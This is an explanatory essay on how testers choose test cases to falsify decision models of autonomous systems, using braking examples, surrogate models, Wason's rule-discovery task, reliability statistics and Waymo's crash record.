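# Choosing test cases to falsify a model of how an autonomous system decides

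## What a decision model is, and why the choice of test points matters

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions from information about its surroundings. Examples include self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, unmanned undersea vehicles and software agents built on language models. Before such a system goes into use, testers try to establish how it will behave in the situations it will meet, but they can run it in only a tiny share of them. For the rest, they rely on a decision model, an account of what information drives the system's choices that is precise enough to predict those choices. The testers' model is separate from the system's own software, and it may be wrong.

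A wrong decision model can pass many tests if testers choose them badly. Choosing tests to expose a wrong model differs from testing under typical conditions, where testers sample situations at the frequencies they expect in use to estimate how often the system will succeed.

### What counts as autonomous

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has published several studies of how to test autonomous systems. In one, *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) looked for a definition of autonomy that would show testers where their usual methods might mislead them. They call a system autonomous if it makes decisions from information about its environment within the limits of a specific task. A "decision" here is a selection among alternatives and implies no awareness. A system may set itself a goal (to turn left at the next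 street), judge the current situation (whether a person is looking at it) or select its next action. Many systems do only some of this. A mine-clearing machine might pick its own path and identify the mines while a person decides whether to disarm them, so Porter and colleagues assess autonomy task by task.

On this definition even a pressure-activated landmine is autonomous, since it determines whether a target is present without an operator. Testing one requires no new methods. People understand what sets it off, so they can predict what it will do in untried cases, including that it will not distinguish a valid target from an invalid one. A sentry robot built to shoot enemies who come too close does much the same job, but a tester who does not know how it recognises an enemy or measures closeness can predict very little about it.

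### Test points, the test space and interpolation

A test point is one specific combination of conditions under which testers run the system, such as a car travelling at 10 m/s in light rain at dusk with a parked van ahead. The test space is the set of all combinations they can choose from. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists conditions such as temperature, wind, visibility, sun angle, vegetation, surface hardness, bystanders, wildlife, and the actions of adversaries and teammates. It estimates that a military system has billions to trillions of combinations. The guidebook gives no calculation, but ten conditions with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, and twelve make a trillion.

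In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) see no new difficulty in testing an autonomous function such as anti-lock braking, which compares an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold to decide when to pump the brakes. The difficulty arises when a system combines many sensors and works out its own courses of action. For such systems, they rule out exhaustive testing. They also rule out statistical sampling, because a sample represents the whole only if testers know the distribution to draw it from, and for autonomous systems they probably do not. Repeating a test under the same conditions measures how much the system varies under those conditions, as the Department of Defense points out, but leaves the rest of the test space unexplored.

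So testers run the system at scattered test points and interpolate its behavior between them. Flight testing is the standard example. Engineers know from aerodynamics which factors drive an aircraft's performance and roughly where the edges of its flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can fly safely) should lie. They test near those edges and infer safety inside them and failure outside. The test points can be sparse, and the same theory applies to the next aircraft. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from imprecise data, errors in carrying out the test, or unrecorded factors.

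Porter and colleagues argue that no such theory carries over from one decision system to another. Two cars of the same weight obey the same mechanics, yet one may find its lane from lane markings and the other from a stored map. A tester may therefore vary conditions that have no influence on the system's choice. Ordinary statistical methods for test design do not allow for this, because they quantify measurement error and are based on the assumption that the varied factors are the ones that matter. People do have a working decision model of one another, which they call common sense, but applying it to a machine is risky.

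The Department of Defense guidebook gives an invented example of a car whose vision component learns from example images, with nobody able to see which features it uses. The component triggers a stop whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Suppose a tester varies the distance, angle and weather but always keeps a stop sign in view. The car stops every time as long as the red is visible, and interpolating between those test points correctly predicts how it responds to stop signs. The tester would also predict that the car drives past an awning of the same red, but it would stop.

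### Obtaining a model and trying to break it

If testers lack a theory of how a system decides, they have to build one for each system. This is the core of the framework in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, in which testers obtain a decision model, verify and validate it, and then accredit it, meaning they officially accept it for a stated use.

How testers obtain the model depends on the system's design. Some software processes human-readable symbols and passes them between separate modules, so testers can read the model off the design. They can't do this with a single large neural network, so they must feed it many inputs and map which features change the output. For mixed designs, Porter and colleagues recommend tracing how information flows between modules, then feeding synthetic inputs into each module alone and afterwards into longer and longer chains of modules.

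Testers who want to learn from data how a physical system decides must have it make choices on a test range or in a simulation. To know whether a simulation is good enough, they must know which features of the world matter to the system, which is what they are trying to find out. Manufacturers can also withhold both the data and their own knowledge of how the system decides. The programmes that Porter and colleagues had encountered refused to share information about the system's decision-making with testers or to let anyone instrument the system.

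The next step is a quick screening, because some models are enough to show that the system will fail. For example, if a car finds the edge of the road from painted lines, we can tell without a test drive that it will fail on a gravel track, which has none.

To verify a model that passes, testers check whether it adequately explains the system's behaviour. To validate it, they check whether it still does so under realistic conditions. In practice, they derive predictions from the model and compare them with what the real decision software does. They begin in simulation, use the results to justify limited live trials, and use those trials to check both the simulation and the decision model. Porter and colleagues expect the model to fail during this process and testers to revise it and test it again. The model need not be complete, only correct enough for the inferences someone wants to draw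 from it, so a soldier deciding in the field whether to switch a system on needs a different model from a tester extrapolating from a trial.

Every run takes time and money, so the choice of test points matters. The framework starts from the tenet that "we cannot prove, only falsify", and values a test point by how informative it is about the model. Testers may learn little from retesting the centre of the performance envelope, where success is expected. They learn more from brittle edges and from discontinuities, which are places in the test space where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. A test point may also be of little help if two competing models predict the same behaviour there.

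Porter and colleagues hedge this advice, and they support it with reasoning rather than a trial comparing ways of choosing tests. They leave the question of which statistical design would best implement it to later papers.

A decision model is a general claim that the system does a certain thing in every situation of a certain kind. If a thousand runs agree with the model but there are a trillion possible situations, nearly all of the claim is still unchecked, and the next run may contradict it. One contrary run refutes the claim, provided the cause was not a broken sensor or some other fault outside the model. Agreeing runs still support the model, and they support it more strongly when a wrong model would probably have failed the test.

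### The car and the cliff

In many parts of the world, the ground rises at the edge of a road, for example to a kerb, a pavement or a bank of earth. Porter and colleagues imagine an autonomous car trained and tested only in such places. It may have learned to detect the rise, and it will appear to detect the edge of the road perfectly well. When it comes to a cliff, where there is no rise, it drives off.

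Before the cliff test, the testers' decision model was that the car keeps away from road edges. A rival model is another decision model that fits the results so far but predicts different behaviour somewhere. One rival here was that the car keeps away from rises in the ground. Both models predict the same behaviour on streets with kerbs, so no amount of driving on such streets could have shown which was right. One run beside a shallow ditch might have distinguished them. Because the car treated the cliff exactly as it had treated every other stretch of road, Porter and colleagues take the result as evidence against the testers' model and deny that the car's behaviour was discontinuous, though others read such results differently.

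The car is imaginary, but the mechanism is a familiar worry in machine learning. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) mentions image-analysis systems that learned to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. It names no system and cites no study, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

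### Two meanings of falsification

The engineering literature also uses "falsification" in another sense. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso and Moss, 2020) uses it for finding disturbances in the environment that cause a system to fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines it as finding a parameter value and an input for which the system's behaviour violates a required property. A plainer name for this is failure search. Model falsification, by contrast, means showing that the system does not behave as a decision model predicts, whether the behaviour is good or bad.

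Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, has behaved badly in a way that anyone who knew its design could have predicted. As Sparrow and colleagues describe it, the car's radar gave many false alarms for stationary objects while the car was moving. To avoid frequent and possibly dangerous stops, the designers had Autopilot ignore radar returns from stationary objects and left those objects to the driver. In two incidents, a Tesla on Autopilot then ran into a stationary fire engine at 60 mph. Sparrow and colleagues wrote before the official investigations had finished, and judged only that the system had likely behaved as intended. If they were right, finding such a collision in simulation would have been a success for a failure search, but it would not have falsified a decision model that included the rule about stationary objects, because that model would have predicted the crash.

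A system can behave well in a way that nobody predicted. Suppose testers believe that a car finds obstacles by camera alone. They run it towards a foam block in fog too thick for the camera, expecting a collision, and the car stops in good time. Testers searching only for failures would have nothing to record. Yet the result is strong evidence against the decision model, since something other than the camera must have informed the choice to stop, and it casts doubt on every other prediction the testers drew from the model.

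Porter and colleagues hold that an unpredicted success damages confidence in such inferences as much as an unpredicted failure does. They suggest that in the long run unpredictable behaviour may be a bigger problem for operations than bad but explainable behaviour, because people can plan around a weakness they know about. That ranking depends on how much people rely on prediction. A regulator who wants to know whether a car can kill a pedestrian needs a failure search, however good the decision model is. The two kinds of search can succeed at the same test point, as they do at the cliff.

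### The braking example

A small invented case makes the differences easy to calculate. A vehicle drives at constant speed along a straight, level, dry road towards a stationary obstacle, and at some distance it begins to brake. Testers have three rival models of when it does so:

- **Distance model:** the vehicle brakes when the obstacle is within 20 m.
- **Time model:** it brakes when it is within 2 s of impact at its present speed. At a speed of *v* metres per second, that happens at a distance of 2*v* metres.
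- **Deceleration model:** it brakes when stopping short of the obstacle would need a deceleration of more than 2.5 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* within a distance *d* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*), which passes 2.5 when *d* falls below *v*²/5.

The predicted braking distances are as follows.

| Speed | Distance model | Time model | Deceleration model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 20 m | 10 m | 5 m |
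| 10 m/s | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 15 m/s | 20 m | 30 m | 45 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 40 m | 80 m |

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), all three models predict that the vehicle will begin to brake at 20 m, so tests at that speed cannot distinguish between them, however many are run. At 20 m/s, the models predict 20, 40 and 80 m. This makes it a discriminating test, which is a test point at which rival models predict different behaviour. If the vehicle began to brake at about 40 m, the distance and deceleration models would be wrong. The time model would fit the result but would not be proved, because another model might also predict 40 m.

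The same figures show the difference between the two meanings of falsification. If the distance model is true, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s has 20 m to stop. That takes 10 m/s², slightly more than the acceleration of gravity and more than most road tyres can deliver. The vehicle hits the obstacle, as the model predicts, so the test reveals a safety failure but does not refute the model. Now suppose the testers believe the distance model, but the vehicle brakes at 80 m instead. It stops gently and safely, but braking at that distance shows that the model is false.

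## Writing the decision model down so that a test can contradict it

A test can contradict a decision model only if the model rules out some result. So before the first run, testers have to name the decision, find a model of it, derive a prediction from the model, choose which conditions to vary, and list the rival models that past results have not ruled out. These steps add detail to the framework of obtaining, verifying and validating a model.

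### Naming the decision

Porter and colleagues recommend that testers break each mission into tasks and sub-tasks. One method, hierarchical task analysis, produces a tree in which each task branches into its steps. Testers then mark the steps at which the system itself decides and note whether it sets a goal, judges the situation or selects an action. Early tests need a finer breakdown than later ones.

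The vehicle in the braking example has a mission, which is to drive a route without hitting anything. One of its tasks is to deal with a stationary obstacle ahead, which involves detecting the obstacle, estimating its distance and choosing when to brake. The distance, time and deceleration models all concern the choice of when to brake. Late braking alone does not show whether any of these models is right or wrong, because the vehicle may have detected the obstacle late. Sparrow and colleagues say that, for autonomous systems in general, a wrong response alone does not show whether the fault lay in the sensor, perception, reasoning or the selection of an action. To test the braking choice, testers therefore need a record of the distance and speed that the vehicle's software estimated, as well as the true values.

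Official requirements often lack this detail. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. The guidebook asks for requirements that state which decisions the system must make, what knowledge it needs for them, how to judge their effectiveness and what operating conditions it will decide under. A decision model can omit the standard of effectiveness, but it must include a rule that links the system's knowledge to its choice.

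### Where the model comes from

Design documents describe what the designers intended. Porter and colleagues warn that the finished system may differ, because programmers implemented the strategy incorrectly or training did not optimise some step well enough. Even testers who can read every rule in the software may struggle to work out how hundreds of rules combine across all operating conditions.

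Testers can record what a component that learned from data does in many situations, then fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the record. A common choice is a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about measured quantities ("is the distance below 20 m?") that ends in a predicted action. Researchers usually measure a surrogate's fidelity as the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the component.

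Much of the recent work on surrogates uses systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to play video games or control simulated machines. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports fidelity for two Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability for each action) agreed with one trained system on 82.9% of actions but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with another system on 54.7% of actions but scored slightly higher than that system.

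The tree that played well would be a poor decision model for a tester who wants to predict the system, because it was wrong about nearly half of the system's choices. The 82.9% figure also needs care, because it averages over the situations that came up in play. A surrogate that always predicted "keep driving" would agree with a real vehicle almost all the time on an ordinary journey and would miss every decision to brake. *ReShap* (2026), which compares three types of surrogate, includes an extreme case. One type of system took fewer than two distinct actions in its recorded runs on the same two games, so the comparison omits the logistic regression. A constant prediction would match such a record perfectly, but a tester could not use it to learn what would make the system act differently. It is therefore better to calculate fidelity separately for each action and for the conditions that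 matter most.

A surrogate can also match the system on recorded situations but behave differently once it is in control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart by applying a smoothly varying force. A decision tree fitted to the network could output only a few levels of force, but on the same recorded situations its force still rose and fell with the network's. When the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between levels, and the pole swung between two angles instead of staying almost vertical. A tester who used the tree to look for abrupt changes in behaviour could mistake the tree's jumps in force for the network's.

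One remedy is to collect more data where the surrogate goes wrong. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) does this with DAgger, an algorithm that alternates between fitting the tree and letting it act. Whenever the tree reaches new situations, the algorithm adds the actions the original system would take there to the data and refits the tree. This requires access to the original system, and the data still cover only situations that the system or the tree reaches.

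Testers should also check a surrogate on data they did not use to fit it. *ORCAID* (2026) does this for rule-based surrogates of systems that control continuous quantities, comparing them by their squared error on test data. It then uses the rules to look for weaknesses in the original system, for example by mirroring a rule along an axis and forcing the system to follow the mirrored version, and notes that the surrogate's quality matters for this kind of testing. For surrogates of whole simulations, the Department of Defense recommends watching for overfitting (a close match to the fitted data that fails on new data) and examining the residuals (the differences between predicted and actual values). If the residuals are large mainly at night, for example, the surrogate probably fails to capture some effect of light.

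Testers also cannot use recorded inputs to observe how a system chooses what to look at. Porter and colleagues give the example of a drone that moves to get a better view of an ambiguous object. If testers feed it old footage, the footage stays the same whatever the drone decides.

With a mixed design, testers need to fit surrogates only to the modules they cannot read. But errors in one module can grow as they pass through the next, and modules that work on their own may behave differently when feedback connects them.

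Systems built on language models offer another source of candidate decision models, since they can explain their own answers. Researchers test such an explanation by asking whether it helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed question. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language-model judges make predictions before and after they see the explanation, which shows how much it adds to what they could have guessed without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a separate language model as the predictor. In one task, the model under study answers a question about heart disease and explains its answer, and the predictor then uses the explanation to predict the model's answer in a related case. For every model evaluated, the explanations contained information that helped the predictor, including some that an outside observer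 could not have supplied. Explanations are therefore a good place to look for candidates, but any single explanation may be false, so testers still have to check the candidate against behaviour.

### From a description to a prediction

No test can contradict the model that a vehicle "brakes for pedestrians when necessary", because nobody can tell whether braking was necessary without looking at what the vehicle did. If the vehicle brakes, testers can conclude that braking was necessary, and if it drives past someone without braking, that it was not. Even after a collision, a defender of the model could argue that the vehicle had not judged braking necessary.

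To repair it, testers replace "necessary" with conditions they can measure independently of the vehicle's behaviour and give a probability for each possible action under each condition. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Begins braking 1.8–2.2 s before reaching the person | Begins braking earlier or later | Does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing in the vehicle's lane | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
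| Adult standing at least 3 m outside the lane | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The second row is as important as the first, because without it a vehicle that braked for everyone in sight would fit the model. The table has no row for a person 1 m outside the lane, so the testers must either add one or accept that the model does not cover that case.

They also need a tolerance, which is how far a result may lie from the prediction before it counts as a miss. In the braking example, the time model predicts that a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s begins to brake at 40 m. The testers might define the start of braking as the moment when deceleration passes 0.5 m/s². If their instruments locate the vehicle to within 0.5 m and the start of braking to within 0.1 s, during which the vehicle travels 2 m, measurement error alone could shift the result by up to 2.5 m. A tolerance of 3 m would allow for this error,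 and any distance from 37 to 43 m would agree with the model. With a tolerance of 25 m, braking at 20 m would also agree with the time model, even though that is what the distance model predicts.

The testers have to fix the tolerance before the run, since anyone who likes the model could otherwise widen the tolerance afterwards until the result fits. They also need to decide how many misses to allow. If the model gives a 5% chance of a miss on each run, one miss is only weak evidence against it. But if the model is right, three or more misses in ten independent runs under the same condition would occur only about 1% of the time, so the testers could decide in advance to reject the model after three misses.

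### Choosing factors and ranges

A factor is a condition that testers vary, such as speed or light. Some factors change which decision is right. For example, a vehicle should brake sooner at higher speed. People who know the task can list these factors. Other factors, such as low sun shining into a camera, make the right decision harder for the system to reach. Porter and colleagues call for experts on the system to identify these. They expect testers to discover some factors only by experiment.

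Testers also need to vary each factor over a range wide enough for a wrong model's predictions to miss the results. If they varied the speed in the braking example only between 9 and 11 m/s, the three models' predictions would never differ by more than 4.2 m. The windows of 3 m either side of each prediction would then overlap, so some results would fit all three models.

Tests should also vary factors that the model treats as irrelevant. All three braking models use only speed and distance, which implies that the light, the slope of the road and the material of the obstacle make no difference. If every test takes place at noon on a level road with the same obstacle, the tests can't check this. The red awning in the stop-sign example exposed an omission of this kind.

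Testers can check the factors that the model treats as irrelevant without many extra runs. They can set those factors at random in each run they have already planned, then see whether the wrong predictions cluster under particular conditions. If the model's predictions were wrong in 9 of 20 runs at night and 1 of 20 by day, the model would probably need light as a factor. Testers can at least record conditions they cannot control, such as wind. Random variation is less likely to expose an effect that appears only when several unusual conditions coincide.

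### Generating rival models

A rival model often comes from two cues that always occurred together, as the road edge and the rise in the ground did before the cliff test. To find rival models, testers list everything the system's sensors can detect, then check the training data and past tests for cues that were present whenever the system acted.

Suppose the vehicle in the braking example has a camera and a radar. In past tests, it braked for a foam block covered in foil, which both sensors could detect, and did not brake on an empty road. At least four rules fit those results.

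| Obstacle detectable by | Camera rule | Radar rule | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Neither sensor | Does not brake | Does not brake | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| Camera only | Brakes | Does not brake | Does not brake | Brakes |
| Radar only | Does not brake | Brakes | Does not brake | Brakes |

The number of rival rules that fit the past tests grows quickly with the number of cues. Two cues can be present or absent in four combinations. The past tests covered two of them, and the vehicle might brake or not in each of the other two, so 2² = 4 rules fit. With three cues that always occurred together, six combinations remain untested and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. Testers cannot consider them all, so they need to use the system's design to judge which are plausible. If they have fitted a surrogate, they can also leave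 out one cue at a time and refit it. If the fit stays just as good, they cannot tell from the record whether the system uses that cue.

### Why testers stop at one model

People easily become confident in a rule without looking for another that fits. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, demonstrated this with 29 psychology undergraduates. He told each student that 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The student then wrote down more sets of three numbers and a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. Students were told to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they could keep trying until the 45-minute session ended. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

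Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one announced none. One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four sets fitted Wason's rule, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried an average of 3.68 sets beforehand, compared with 8.0 for the six who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried a single set that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. After Wason rejected a rule, the next set the student tried still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases.

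The participants were students solving a puzzle, so the figures do not show how often test engineers make the same mistake. Wason had also designed the task so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that his students had used a strategy that often works. They call it positive testing, which means trying cases where one's own rule predicts "yes". A positive test refutes the rule if the answer is "no". Whether any positive test can do so depends on how the cases covered by the tested rule overlap with those covered by the true one.

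In the drawings below, square brackets enclose the cases where the tested rule predicts "yes", and round brackets enclose the cases where the true answer is "yes". The tested rule is "increasing by 2" for the numbers and the camera rule for the vehicle.

| Relation | True rule for the numbers | True rule for the vehicle | Can a test where the tested rule predicts "yes" refute it? | Can a test where it predicts "no" refute it? |
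|---|---|---|---|---|
| `( [ ] )` Tested rule too narrow | Increasing | Either sensor is enough | Never | Yes |
| `[ ( ) ]` Tested rule too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Both sensors are needed | Yes | Never |
| `( [ ) ]` Partial overlap | Three even numbers | Radar rule | Yes | Yes |
| `( ) [ ]` No overlap | Decreasing | Brakes only when the camera detects nothing | Always | Yes |
| `([ ])` Same cases | Increasing by 2 | Camera rule | Never | Never |

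Wason's students were in the position described in the first row. Any numbers that increase by 2 also increase, so they could have kept testing such sets forever without hearing "no". Testers who believe the camera rule would be in the same position if either sensor alone could trigger braking. The vehicle would brake for every obstacle they showed the camera, whatever its shape or colour. To refute the rule, they would have to try an obstacle that only the radar could detect. If the vehicle needed both sensors to brake, the result of that test would fit the camera rule, and they would instead need a block that only the camera could detect.

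Testers do not know in advance which row applies, but they may be able to estimate which kind of test is more likely to expose an error. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests, which try cases where the tested rule predicts "yes", are more likely to do so when "yes" is the answer in fewer than half of all cases and the rule predicts "yes" about as often as it occurs. Suppose a vehicle brakes at 100 of 1,000 possible test points. The testers' model also predicts braking at 100 points, but the vehicle brakes at only 80 of them. A test chosen at random from the points where the model predicts braking has a 20 in 100 chance of refuting the model. A test chosen at random from the other points has a 20 in 900 chance, or about 2%. In general, if the vehicle brakes at a share *p* of the test points and the model predicts braking at the same share, the first chance is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the second.

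Positive tests lose this advantage if the model is too narrow. If the model predicted braking at only 50 points and the vehicle braked at all of them, positive tests would have no chance of refuting it, while a test at one of the other 950 points would have a chance of 50 in 950. The severity of each error also matters. Positive tests can reveal cases where the vehicle fails to brake although the model predicts it will, and those are the most worrying errors when a pedestrian is in the road.

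People did much better at Wason's task in a version that Tweney and colleagues ran in 1980, in which the experimenter labelled each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of answering "yes" or "no". "DAX" meant increasing numbers and "MED" meant everything else, so the problem was logically the same. Klayman and Ha report that participants made even fewer tests in which they expected a "no". But the participants treated DAX and MED as two rules and tried sets that should fit each, which led them to test sets that didn't fit their first guess.

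Testers can do the same by giving each rival model a name and its own list of predictions. They could refute a model without a rival, just as Wason noted that his students needed only a set that broke their rule and still fitted his. But a tester can depart from the camera rule in countless ways, and in most of them the vehicle would drive on as predicted. A tester who has written down the radar rule has a reason to try a foil-covered block in thick fog.

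## What testing under typical conditions can and cannot show

An operational profile gives the probability of each condition in use. For example, a delivery robot might make 70% of its journeys in daylight, 25% in the dark and 5% in heavy rain. In typical-condition testing, testers draw test points at those frequencies, so the share of runs that fail estimates the share that will fail in use. No other kind of testing estimates this so directly. Testers do not need a decision model or a theory of what causes failures, and the tests are most likely to reveal the failures that users would meet most often.

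A search for failures does not by itself estimate how often a system will fail. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* that testing only the worst cases gives a different failure rate from random sampling. Even methods that oversample dangerous cases and correct for it afterwards need some runs in obviously safe conditions. A regulator, insurer or buyer who wants to know the failure rate therefore has good reason to ask for tests under typical conditions.

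### How many runs without a failure are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run, and no run influences another. The chance that it completes *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need enough runs that a system with that failure probability would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

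To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p* = 1 in 10,000, testers need 29,956 runs without a failure. They need 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 299 for 1 in 100. When *p* is small, the number of runs is close to 3/*p*. Testers who decide beforehand to tolerate one failure need about 47,400 runs to make the claim of 1 in 10,000.

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is, in that a system that fails once in 10,000 runs would still pass such a trial one time in twenty. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which a thousand approaches to one junction on the same sunny afternoon would not be. It also assumes that the test points follow the operational profile, the software stays the same and testers notice every failure.

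### When the profile is wrong or the software changes

Suppose a vehicle fails to brake in 1 of 100,000 approaches by day and 1 of 1,000 at night. Testers assume that 1% of approaches happen at night and sample their test runs in that proportion. The vehicle then fails about once in 50,000 runs. It has a 55% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a failure, after which the testers would report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If 20% of approaches in actual use happen at night, the vehicle fails about once in 4,800 approaches, ten times as often as in the tests. Only about 300 of the test runs took place at night, which is enough to claim a night-time failure rate below 1% but not to support a lower limit.

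Sparrow and colleagues doubted that testers of autonomous systems would know the operational profile in advance. Writing about software in general, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from measurements in another. A fleet already in service avoids some of this difficulty because its journeys are a sample of actual use, but a new city or season changes the profile.

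A software change also weakens the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that most methods for predicting reliability from past failures assume that every repair works. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure. On the strictest reading, testers who change one line after 29,000 successful runs have to start again at zero. They can keep some of the earlier evidence if they can show that the change affects only part of the system, but showing this requires knowledge of the design, which they can't get from the run count.

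### Why testing alone could not establish extreme reliability

Aviation has long set reliability targets that would take an enormous amount of testing to verify. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission may be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

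Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend fitted to those figures continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

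Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit using Bayesian probability, which measures how strongly someone should believe a claim given the evidence. For an observer with no prior view of the failure rate, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of 1,000 more is 50%, and the chance of 9,000 more is 10%. The observer needs other evidence to justify more confidence than that. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message posted to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, defends this way of reasoning for autonomous cars. It argues that nobody would develop one without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives, so the useful calculation is how much confidence the driving adds.

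These results concern extreme targets and systems that receive many inputs per second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and testers could try each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same one-in-a-billion target. They doubted that real-time systems would ever allow such fast testing, since a slower system usually takes longer to process each input.

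The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence, using the failure-free formula, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

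That assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for a 95% interval. At the human death rate, recording that many would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for a hundred cars. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them, at least for deaths.

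*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the exact formula above, and it matters little when the expected count is 96.

### What a driverless fleet's record shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding about 50 million a quarter. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same five urban areas, regardless of who was at fault.

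| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 0.055 | 0.031–0.091 | 1.49 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.011 | 0.002–0.032 | 0.21 |

The intervals are calculated from the number of crashes, on the assumption that crashes are independent, and they exclude any error in the human benchmark. The first rate is based on about 182 crashes and the second on 15. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

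The benchmark needs scrutiny because Waymo builds it. Drivers do not report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human figures. Without that correction, the human rate would still be above 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, nearly four times Waymo's. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out motorways, covers areas with hardly any snow and does not fully allow for the time of day.

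The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million earlier miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic adds that Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure, but that its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'. A good average over several cities therefore does not guarantee a good result in each, though single-city estimates are less certain.

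Ordinary driving has now produced enough evidence to answer a question about injuries that was out of reach in 2016, but not the same question about deaths. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would need about another 43 years to reach 8.8 billion miles. Waymo also collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, after someone had already judged the cars safe enough to use.

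### The school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo changed its software and filed a recall, but the school district in Austin reported that the cars kept passing stopped buses after the change.

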